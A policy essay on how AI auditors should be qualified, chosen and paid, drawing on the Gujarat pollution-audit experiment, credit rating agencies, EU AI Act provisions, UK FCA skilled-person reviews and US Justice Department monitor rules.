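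AI auditors should still have to meet some qualification requirements. New York's bias audit law sets none, and some audits done under it used measurements that didn't match how employers used the tools. But the points above are a good reason to prefer credentials that expire, cover a narrow speciality and assess whether someone can design and defend a sound test. A small laboratory could also work under an accredited lead firm that carries the insurance and is responsible for the result.

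Accreditors could also measure competence more directly. Testing laboratories in other fields take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine identical samples and an organiser compares their results. An organiser could test AI auditors in the same way, by giving ten auditors the same CV screener with a dozen hidden faults, some in the software and some in the vendor's records. If a university group found ten of the faults and a famous firm found four, the group would have a strong case for getting the work, even if it had little paperwork. The organiser would need new faults for every round, because the auditors would soon learn the old ones.

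## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who can find ten of twelve hidden faults in a CV screener may still report only four if the vendor chooses next year's auditor.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a vendor pays an audit firm a fixed yearly fee, of which $100,000 is profit, and the firm expects to keep the client for five more years. This year the firm finds that the vendor's tool marks down applicants with foreign names.

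If the firm reports the fault, the vendor is 40 percentage points more likely to drop the firm, which therefore expects to lose 40% of $500,000, or $200,000. If it leaves the fault out, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $1 million in fines and lost clients. The expected cost of leaving the fault out is therefore $50,000, which is $150,000 less than the expected cost of reporting it.

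Now suppose a regulator, instead of the vendor, chooses who audits the vendor next year. Reporting the fault no longer puts the firm's future fees at risk, so it costs the firm nothing, while leaving it out still has an expected cost of $50,000. The firm now does better by reporting the fault, although its fee and client are the same.

That $50,000 advantage comes entirely from the chance of getting caught, and a vendor could outweigh it with a $60,000 bribe. If nobody checked the firm's work, the firm would profit most by skipping the testing and making up the results. More checking could also work without changing who chooses the auditor. If the chance of getting caught rose above 20%, hiding the fault would cost the firm more than the $200,000 that an honest report puts at risk.

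Few auditors consciously make this calculation. Bazerman and his co-authors have suggested that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, an auditor might soften a report without noticing, and better incentives might not help. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

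The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, despite the system's safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

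Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

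1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

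Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants that were still under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were largely false. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% there. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors found it cheaper to write down a compliant reading than to take measurements.

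The new rules made the reports much more accurate. These figures cover all the pollutants, and the percentages for the new rules are approximate:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported too many plants as just below the limit for suspended particles.

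Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Accreditation alone hadn't kept firms honest, since every firm in the experiment was accredited.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, it was nearly seven times the legal limit.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of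 the overall difference. Capping their readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit is likely to change a company's behaviour only if somebody acts on the result, and New York's bias audit law doesn't require anyone to do so.

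The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, and warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The Gujarat experiment can't show how much assigning the auditors achieved by itself, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that regulators should choose auditors.

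Two of the parts, the bonuses and the re-checks, have some weaker evidence of their own. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but not under the old rules. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a college had re-checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. There is no comparable evidence to separate the effect of assignment from that of central payment.

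Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody re-checked it. Re-checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors to plants would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, and it counts against changing only who appoints the auditor.

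The Gujarat result is hard to transfer from pollution audits to AI audits. A factory's emissions have a numerical limit, and a second team can measure them again with the same equipment. A second team could also rerun a fifth of the tests on a CV screener, but it would struggle to re-check a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had at least 34 certified audit firms in each year of the experiment, and most could do the same job. A frontier audit needs rarer skills, and an auditor may take months to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

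The two-year experiment was also too short to reveal problems that might have developed later, such as collusion between the auditors and the colleges doing the re-checks.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to thousands of securities backed by home loans. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) reports that 90% of those from 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade, the level many large investors require. Agencies earned about three times as much for rating these products as for rating ordinary bonds. They also advised issuers on how to get better grades, which is like an AI auditor helping a vendor design a tool to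 pass the auditor's tests.

Internal emails show that at least some rating agency staff were worried about losing customers. In one, which Franken read out in the US Senate (*Credit Rating Agencies*, 2013), an official at Standard & Poor's (S&P) discussed adjusting the criteria for certain products "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that look for the same effect in data. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This link with money is important because a constant difference might only mean that one agency was stricter. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings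 team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Neither study was an experiment, and the rating agencies had other problems. The Congressional Research Service (2021) says that shopping for favourable ratings "may have played a role" in inflating them, and lists high industry concentration among other possible causes. Still, the pattern is consistent with the one in Gujarat, even though these firms were much more sophisticated and operated in a rich country.

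### Why the United States didn't assign rating agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured finance products, such as bundles of home loans, from choosing the agency that provides the initial rating. The amendment, by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, passed 64 to 35, according to HousingWire. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to set up a board that would assign an agency to each product.

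Franken described a board made up mainly of investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, with some seats for rating agencies, banks and academics. The board would choose agencies based on their capacity and expertise and, once there was enough evidence, their track record. Accurate agencies would get more work, and small ones would get a chance to compete with the three that issued about 91% of these ratings.

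Congress weakened the plan before it became law that July as section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act. The final text required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC was to use the Senate's design unless it decided that another would be better. Although phrased as a requirement, this left the SEC a great deal of discretion.

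The SEC delivered its study in December 2012, five months late. The law firm Orrick says the SEC considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme for unpaid ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. The SEC recommended none of them and proposed a roundtable, which took place in May 2013.

The existing programme made issuers share their data so that rival agencies could publish unpaid ratings, in the hope that this would keep the paid agencies honest. By the time of the study, it had produced one or two ratings. One SEC commissioner pointed out that an agency is unlikely to win customers by publishing harsh ratings for free, because the issuers being rated are the ones who pay.

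The industry opposed assignment. At the roundtable, S&P warned that a government system could create uncertainty, slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. The American Securitization Forum, a trade group, complained that a government-backed board would replace the agencies' independent judgement. CEPR (2013), a think tank, replied that the government already decided which agencies' ratings were acceptable. That reply is incomplete, because approving an agency is a smaller power than assigning it a particular job. The trade group's complaint was also weak, because the agency chosen by the board would still have decided the rating.

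Hamilton (2013) reports that two Republican House committee chairmen urged the SEC to deal first with another part of Dodd-Frank, which required it to remove references to credit ratings from its own rules.

In August 2014, the SEC voted three to two to adopt stricter rules on conflicts of interest, transparency and accountability. The Wall Street Journal (2014) had reported that the SEC wasn't expected to change the issuer-pays model. Federal Financial Analytics' *SEC Clamps Down on Credit Rating Agencies* (2014) reports that Commissioner Luis Aguilar supported the rules but wanted more attention to the conflicts he thought this model inevitably creates. Section 939F remained law, but the SEC didn't set up the board.

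Nobody tried assignment, so we can't tell from this history whether it would have improved ratings. Dyess expects the board would have brought its own conflicts and bureaucracy, but concludes that it was still the best option available. An industry can outlast a reform when the law lets the regulator decide whether to act, as happened here. A legislature that wants someone other than the audited company to choose AI auditors would do better to write that into the law, as the EU did when it gave the Commission the power to choose the notified body for systems the AI Office supervises.

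### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

The main argument for letting the company choose its auditor is that a good auditor has too much to lose by lying. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) traces this argument through decades of writing on financial markets. An auditor with many clients has a reputation worth far more than the fees from any one of them, and would risk that reputation by helping one client deceive the public.

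If the firm in the invented example had 1,000 clients, each worth $100,000 a year in profit, a scandal that drove away 5% of them for five years would cost it $25 million. Even with a 5% chance of getting caught, hiding the fault would have an expected cost of $1.25 million, far more than the $200,000 the firm expects to lose by reporting it. A large firm should therefore be honest even if the vendor chooses and pays it.

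There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where related work by Duflo and her co-authors found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Mandatory audits should strengthen the effect, because a company can't do without an auditor's signature when the auditor refuses to sign.

But the argument depends on several conditions that often fail. Langenbucher notes that the market may never find out that an auditor got something wrong. One client can become so valuable that its fees outweigh the firm's wider reputation, especially if the client also buys consulting. A firm near the end of its life has less reason to protect its reputation, and an individual partner may care more about keeping a big client than about the firm's reputation in ten years.

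Arthur Andersen and S&P both had famous names to protect. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, which it also audited. When the Justice Department sued S&P over its ratings, S&P asked the judge to dismiss the case, citing an earlier ruling that its claims of independence and objectivity were "mere puffery". The judge refused, but it's hard to rely on a firm's reputation for independence when its own lawyers argue that its claims of independence shouldn't be taken seriously.

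In a summary of her paper, Langenbucher argues that new specialist AI auditors lack the "reputational capital" that is supposed to discipline them, which gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. A start-up with three clients and no public record could make more money by pleasing all three than by building a reputation for strictness that might take ten years to pay off. Established accounting firms have valuable reputations, but they earned them by auditing accounts, so customers can't infer from them that the firms are good at testing language models.

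The argument doesn't apply equally to every newcomer. A small non-profit evaluator may have little to offer except its credibility, and its founders may care more about AI safety than about fees. But the value of an auditor's reputation depends on who hires it. Being known for leniency can attract more work than being known for accuracy when the audited companies choose, while accuracy is more likely to attract work when insurers or regulators do.

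A tougher alternative is to make auditors pay whenever a product they approved causes harm, even if they weren't careless. Langenbucher rejects this for now because terms such as "fairness" have no settled definition, so auditors couldn't know how to avoid liability. She prefers accreditation, independence rules and public disclosure of the methods auditors use. Reputation can only discourage leniency if people can tell which auditors are lenient, and disclosure would make that easier.

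### Who else could pay?

Today, philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessments of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits can turn into rubber stamps when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They discuss several alternatives and say that insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers. But they don't recommend a specific alternative, because there is little evidence about which ones work.

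| | Who chooses the auditor | Where the money comes from | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The insurer | Premiums | The insurer loses money if the audit is wrong | It cares mainly about the losses it covers |
| Regulator's pool | The regulator | Taxes or charges on companies | The company can't reward a lenient auditor | Depends on the regulator's skill and budget |
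| Industry levy | Whoever the levy's rules name | Compulsory charges on companies | Steady money that a company can't withdraw | Doesn't settle who chooses |
| Common assessment fund | The fund | Contributions from companies and donors | Could start without a new law | Large contributors may gain influence |

**Insurers** have the best reason to want an accurate audit of the harms they cover, since a bad one can cost them money. But if a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $200 million or $20 billion. The insurer may also keep the audit private. Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, add that AI risks can be global and systemic, unlike car accidents, and that insurance won't create the right incentives without strong liability laws.

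**A regulator's pool** is the closest of these models to the Gujarat experiment. The researchers raised the money for the experiment's pool themselves, so it doesn't show whether companies would accept a charge to fund one. A regulator might also prefer auditors who don't embarrass it by finding serious problems in products it has already allowed.

**An industry levy** can finance either a regulator's pool or an independent fund. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. Its advantage over voluntary contributions is that a company can't stop paying after a bad report.

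Koivula and Tlaie propose a **common assessment fund** for frontier developers. An independent non-profit would run it, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them. It would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference. They compare the idea to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

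They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million on their July 2025 figures. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost at least $1 million, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several. The shortage of qualified people would limit the number of audits long before funding did.

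They want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund. That is practical, since its members have the money, but it could undermine the fund's independence. If six companies paid equal shares, one could respond to a harsh report by threatening to leave and take away a sixth of the fund's income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and a board without a company majority would also help.

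A customer, such as the supermarket that wants its CV screener audited, can also pay. Customers suffer if the tool is bad, so they have a better reason than the vendor to choose a strict auditor. But one supermarket may not want to spend $100,000 on a report that helps all its competitors. Its interests also differ from those of job applicants, since it might be content with a tool that finds good cashiers cheaply but treats some applicants unfairly.

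Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If a regulator picks the auditor, sets the fee in advance and requires the company to pay whatever the result, the company has little leverage over the auditor even though it pays. If a fund pays but the company can veto the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat experiment can't show which matters more, because it changed both at once.

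## How is an auditor chosen for a single case?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a frontier developer's safeguards really stop people from using its model to make biological weapons. The law lets the regulator appoint the auditor, so the developer can't reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The regulator still has to find somebody who can do the job. A careful search would go roughly like this:

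1. Define the risk and the scope, including which versions of the model, which safeguards and which documents the audit will cover.
2. List the skills and clearances the work needs. Here, that means microbiologists, people who are good at getting around a model's safeguards, and security clearance for anyone who sees the most dangerous material.
3. Call for candidates, openly if possible, and tell them how much access, time and money they would get.
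4. Check each candidate for conflicts of interest with this particular developer.
5. Appoint one, on terms that the developer can't change later.
6. Write down why that candidate won and the others didn't.
7. Let the developer object by a fixed date, with reasons.

A regulator should set the scope of the audit before choosing the auditor, because if it starts with people it knows, it will tend to design the audit around their expertise. If its preferred team specialises in computer security, for example, the audit may cover the developer's network well but reveal little about biological risks.

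The regulator has to repeat the conflict check for every audit. A microbiologist who helped a developer write its safety tests last year shouldn't audit those tests, but she might be an excellent choice for a different company.

Letting the developer object to a candidate is useful because it may know something the regulator doesn't, for instance that the candidate is talking to a rival about a job. But the right to object shouldn't amount to a veto, because a developer that can keep rejecting candidates can hold out for the auditor it wants.

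### Choosing a notified body under the AI Act

A company that needs a notified body for its face recognition system normally picks one itself. It doesn't have to invite competing offers or explain its choice, and the AI Act has no procedure for anyone else to object. The notified body must still confirm that it is independent of the company.

The company cannot choose its auditor when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, because a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74 of the Act, countries assign this role to their data protection authorities or to another body with the same guarantees of independence. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role.

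This prevents the company from shopping around for an assessor and keeps sensitive police data from private assessors. But a data protection authority may not employ anyone who can test a face recognition model. It will also have to enforce the law against systems it approved, and most officials dislike announcing that their own office made a mistake.

### Article 92 and general-purpose models

The Commission has more control over who examines a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained from the provider aren't enough to judge whether the provider is obeying the law. It can also do so to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

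The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, including members of the panel. They must have the relevant expertise, be able to work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

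Requiring an expert to be independent of every AI provider is much stricter than requiring independence only from the provider under investigation. In an investigation of OpenAI, for example, it would rule out an expert who has never dealt with OpenAI but advises a small medical AI company in Lyon. The stricter rule protects the Commission from accusations of bias, but it leaves fewer experts to choose from when there are already few. Checking for conflicts of interest in each case would exclude fewer good experts.

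Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt separate rules on how experts are selected. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to learn about the provider's own tests and safeguards. The article doesn't give the provider a role in choosing the experts.

### The EU code's search rule

Developers find their own outside evaluators under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The code mainly addresses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for such risks, with two exceptions.

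The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The model must not score more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on up-to-date tests of the relevant abilities. And there must be no known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to make it materially riskier. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify.

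The second exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

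Some exception of this kind is unavoidable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer both runs the search and judges whether it has failed. It could offer four days of access and a low fee in August, receive no applications, and report that nobody suitable came forward. The code also doesn't specify how much weight to give the extra uncertainty. If a model scored just below the developer's own risk threshold for biological weapons, a cautious developer would treat it as over the threshold, but a less cautious one could note the uncertainty in its report and release the model anyway.

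A developer could make its search much more believable by publishing the call, the terms it offered and its reasons for rejecting each applicant. The AI Office could then tell whether there was a real shortage of auditors or the offer was unattractive.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and whose conclusions are free from the developer's control. An ordinary fee probably doesn't count as dependence, but the definition has no threshold. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer is clearly less dependent than one that gets 80%, but the people involved have to judge the cases in between.

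### "Skilled person" reviews in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, orders one-off outside reviews under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The reviewer, called a "skilled person", can be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or somebody with the right technical skills.

Suppose the FCA suspects that an investment firm isn't checking its customers properly for money laundering. According to *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process* in its handbook, the FCA would normally discuss with the firm whether there is another way to get the information, what the review should cover, who should do it and what it is likely to cost. It would also give the firm written notice of the review's purpose, scope and timetable.

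The skilled person can then get the job in one of three ways:

- The firm picks somebody and the FCA approves the choice.
- The FCA names somebody, or gives the firm a shortlist, and the firm makes the appointment.
- The FCA appoints the skilled person and signs the contract itself.

The FCA can make the firm bear the cost even when it signs the contract itself.

In every case, the FCA considers whether the candidate has the necessary skills, can finish on time and knows the firm's type of business. It also looks for conflicts of interest and for "enough detachment" from the firm. For example, someone who helped develop a firm's information system may not be the right person to judge whether the system is adequate.

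The handbook's rules on other ties are looser. The FCA may accept a skilled person who has already worked for the firm, even the firm's own financial auditor, if that would be cost-effective. An auditor who knows the firm needs less time to understand it, but in a serious case that saving seems a poor reason to let an auditor review controls they have already approved.

Who appoints the skilled person also affects who reads the report first. A skilled person appointed by the FCA reports directly to it, while one appointed by the firm normally reports through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. The FCA can still discuss the report with the skilled person without the firm present.

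The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* says that the regulator keeps a panel of approved firms for the contracts it signs itself. The panel is divided by subject, such as financial crime and market abuse. Where appropriate, the regulator runs a tender among these firms and compares their technical ability, available staff, conflicts of interest and price. A regulated firm that makes its own appointment can use the panel but doesn't have to.

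Between April and June 2026, the FCA commissioned eight reviews, three of them about financial crime, and signed none of the contracts itself. One quarter is a small sample, but it suggests that the regulator may mostly approve choices that firms have made. Approving a firm's choice is a weaker safeguard than the law allows, because it is harder for a regulator to reject a qualified, available candidate with a reputation for being pleasant to work with than one who is plainly unsuitable.

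An AI regulator could borrow this procedure to investigate one specific concern, such as a lender's credit-scoring system that seems to reject too many older applicants, without requiring an audit of every lender. If the company has already misled the regulator, the regulator should appoint the auditor itself, because the company can't be trusted to propose one.

### The Ashcroft appointment

American prosecutors sometimes agree not to take a company to trial if it reforms. They typically file charges but put the case on hold under a deferred prosecution agreement, and file no charges under a non-prosecution agreement. Either kind of agreement can require the company to hire an independent monitor, at its own expense, to check that it keeps its promises. Unlike an auditor, a monitor also recommends changes, but the problem of choosing a good one is much the same.

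Until 2008, individual prosecutors handled monitors without formal Department of Justice guidance, according to Mondaq (2008). When prosecutors identified the candidates, they generally named people they knew by reputation or people their colleagues recommended.

In 2007, Christopher Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, approved John Ashcroft as the monitor of Zimmer Holdings, a medical device company. Ashcroft was a former US Attorney General and, as Compliance Week pointed out, Christie's former boss. *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) put the fee Zimmer would pay him at between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work.

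Some commentators called the appointment a conflict of interest. Members of Congress introduced bills, scheduled hearings and asked for an investigation. The department issued its first written rules on the eve of the hearing at which Ashcroft was due to testify, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

Ashcroft may have been a good choice, but the department had no formal process for comparing candidates, so it had little to show people who doubted that. Most people in a small field would also ask trusted colleagues for a name. AI regulators will be tempted to do the same, because many of the people who can evaluate frontier models already know one another.

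### The rules of 2008 and 2025

In *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, Morford (2008) told prosecutors to begin by discussing with the company what qualifications the case required. He noted that an accountant or a scientist might suit some cases better than a lawyer. He also barred senior prosecutors from choosing or vetoing a monitor on their own. A committee that included an ethics adviser had to consider the candidates, and the Deputy Attorney General's office had to approve the selection.

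He allowed more than one method. The company could choose a monitor subject to the government's veto, or the government could name at least three acceptable candidates and let the company pick. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Morford Memo Morphed* describes an unwritten change of policy, in force by 2012, under which companies in major cases nominated the candidates and the department picked from their list.

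The department's Criminal Division now follows a memo from May 2025, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, which builds on Morford's rules:

| | Department-wide rules, 2008 | Criminal Division rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | The company, the government or both | Normally the company, which also names its favourite |
| Number of candidates | At least three, where practicable | Three to five |
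| Past ties to the company | None that would make a reasonable person question the monitor's impartiality | The candidate certifies that it hasn't worked for the company in the past two years and has no interest in it |
| Working for the company afterwards | Banned for at least one year | Banned for at least two years |
| Who decides | A committee considers the candidates; the Deputy Attorney General's office approves | Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one; a committee votes; the Deputy Attorney General's office approves |
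| Record of the reasons | Not required | A memo with the arguments for and against the chosen candidate and a description of the others |
| Fees | Left to the company and the monitor | Capped hourly rates and a budget that the division approves |

The 2025 procedure is the most complete of those described here, and an AI regulator could copy most of it. Requiring prosecutors to write down the reasons against choosing their own candidate is particularly sensible, because it takes them about an hour and makes awkward facts harder to overlook.

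The main weakness of this process is that the company draws up the list, so it can propose three qualified people who all have a reputation for being lenient. The 2008 rules responded to fears that prosecutors would favour their friends, and letting companies nominate candidates makes that less likely. Prosecutors can reject some or all of the candidates and ask for more names, which gives the company another 20 business days. They can draw up their own list only if the company seems unwilling or unable to propose acceptable people and the delay is causing harm.

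One of the bills that some members of Congress favored instead would have created a national list of monitors, Compliance Week reported, but in late 2009 it was still waiting for a House subcommittee to act.

### What happened after the rules changed

In *Corporate Crime*, Larence (2009) reported to Congress for its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that 48 of the 152 agreements prosecutors had made since 1993 required a monitor. Companies had hired 42 different monitors, at least 23 of whom had once worked for the Justice Department. These former employees had left the department an average of 13 years earlier, but five had left within the previous three years. Eight had worked in the same office that was now overseeing the company they monitored.

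These numbers alone don't show favouritism. Former prosecutors know the law that the company broke, and five of the companies GAO interviewed had specifically looked for monitors with experience at the department. But the numbers do show why checking a candidate's ties to the company isn't enough. A monitor may also go easy on the agency that appointed it, for instance by not mentioning that prosecutors had agreed to weak terms. An AI auditor who used to work for the regulator could likewise go easy on it.

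Prosecutors followed the new rules in all four selections they had completed since March 2008, but they hadn't kept full records for two of them. In one case, the Deputy Attorney General had given approval by telephone, and officials had to track down the people on the call, one of whom had left the department, to confirm it. The department introduced a checklist in August 2009.

Before the new rules, choosing a monitor usually took about two months after the agreement was signed. Under the new rules, one selection took 15 months, and two others were still unfinished after more than 17 months. The department said it had struggled to find candidates with the right experience, enough staff and no conflicts of interest involving the company.

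A delay that long would be worse for AI, because a developer's newest model might no longer be a frontier model by the time its auditor started. The current American target is 60 business days, or about three months. A regulator could also set a date after which it appoints the best available candidate and discloses any remaining conflict, but it shouldn't appoint anyone who would be auditing their own work.

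Eight of the 13 companies that GAO interviewed had concerns about their monitor's work or cost. One said that 20 to 30 lawyers billed it every day and that some attended meetings unrelated to the agreement. In a survey of 13 companies, three said their contracts barred them from dismissing the monitor.

That prohibition protects the monitor's independence, but somebody has to be able to dismiss a monitor who wastes money or doesn't turn in reports, and the appointing authority is the obvious choice. Several companies didn't know they could complain to the department. Of the four that knew, three were reluctant because they feared repercussions. One company raised a fee dispute with the prosecutor in its case, who declined to intervene. The company signed the contract anyway to avoid starting on bad terms with its monitor.

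The samples are small, and companies under a monitor have a reason to complain. Still, a right to object is of little use if a company must take its objection to the people who decide whether to prosecute it. An AI regulator could send objections to a separate official, who would check the facts but could not choose the replacement auditor.

The 2025 memo addresses the complaints about cost by limiting monitors' fees and budgets. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists these limits among the memo's most notable changes, along with mandatory meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year. The memo also requires prosecutors to consider more carefully whether they need a monitor at all. Within six months, the department had ended some existing monitorships early, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the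 impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

### When should a public body do the audit itself?

For some audits, the regulator's own staff may be the best choice. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to find a rule for when this is the case. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's audit regime for large online platforms.

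Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an industry scored high on four things:

- the harm that a failure could do to outsiders;
- uncertainty about the risks;
- the cost of checking a company's claims;
- the sensitivity of the information involved.

Stein and colleagues call the combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more in industries with only a few big companies, where there are fewer audits to carry out. Public involvement ranges from heavy in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity to light in radio devices, which private bodies test while the government mostly checks the testers.

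They derive a three-step rule from this. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. Private firms are a better fit when there are many audits and little sensitive information is involved. The third step is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

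An audit of biological safeguards is easy to classify under this rule. It is highly critical because the harm could be enormous, the tests aren't standardised and the results could help an attacker. Stein and colleagues would have government staff take part directly, perhaps in a team with appointed specialists and senior people from the developer. They would leave most checks of a developer's management and security, and standard benchmark tests that need only black-box access, to private auditors under public supervision.

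Dividing the work this way is more convincing than giving all of it to one side. It also meets part of the worry that governments can't hire enough specialists, because they would need them only for the most dangerous tests. They might still need a lot of them. Stein and colleagues estimate the number by taking the public auditors per billion dollars of revenue in another industry and multiplying by 25, since they put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024:

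- medical devices: 6.5 × 25 ≈ 160 auditors
- aviation: 29 × 25 ≈ 720 auditors
- nuclear cybersecurity: 67 × 25 ≈ 1,700 auditors

Some researchers conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of public AI auditors, many times the staff of the EU's evaluation unit, if the risks turn out to be high.

The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. The nuclear figure is scaled up from just 36 people. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed. If the same six developers earned four times as much, the formula would give four times as many auditors, even if there were no more models to test.

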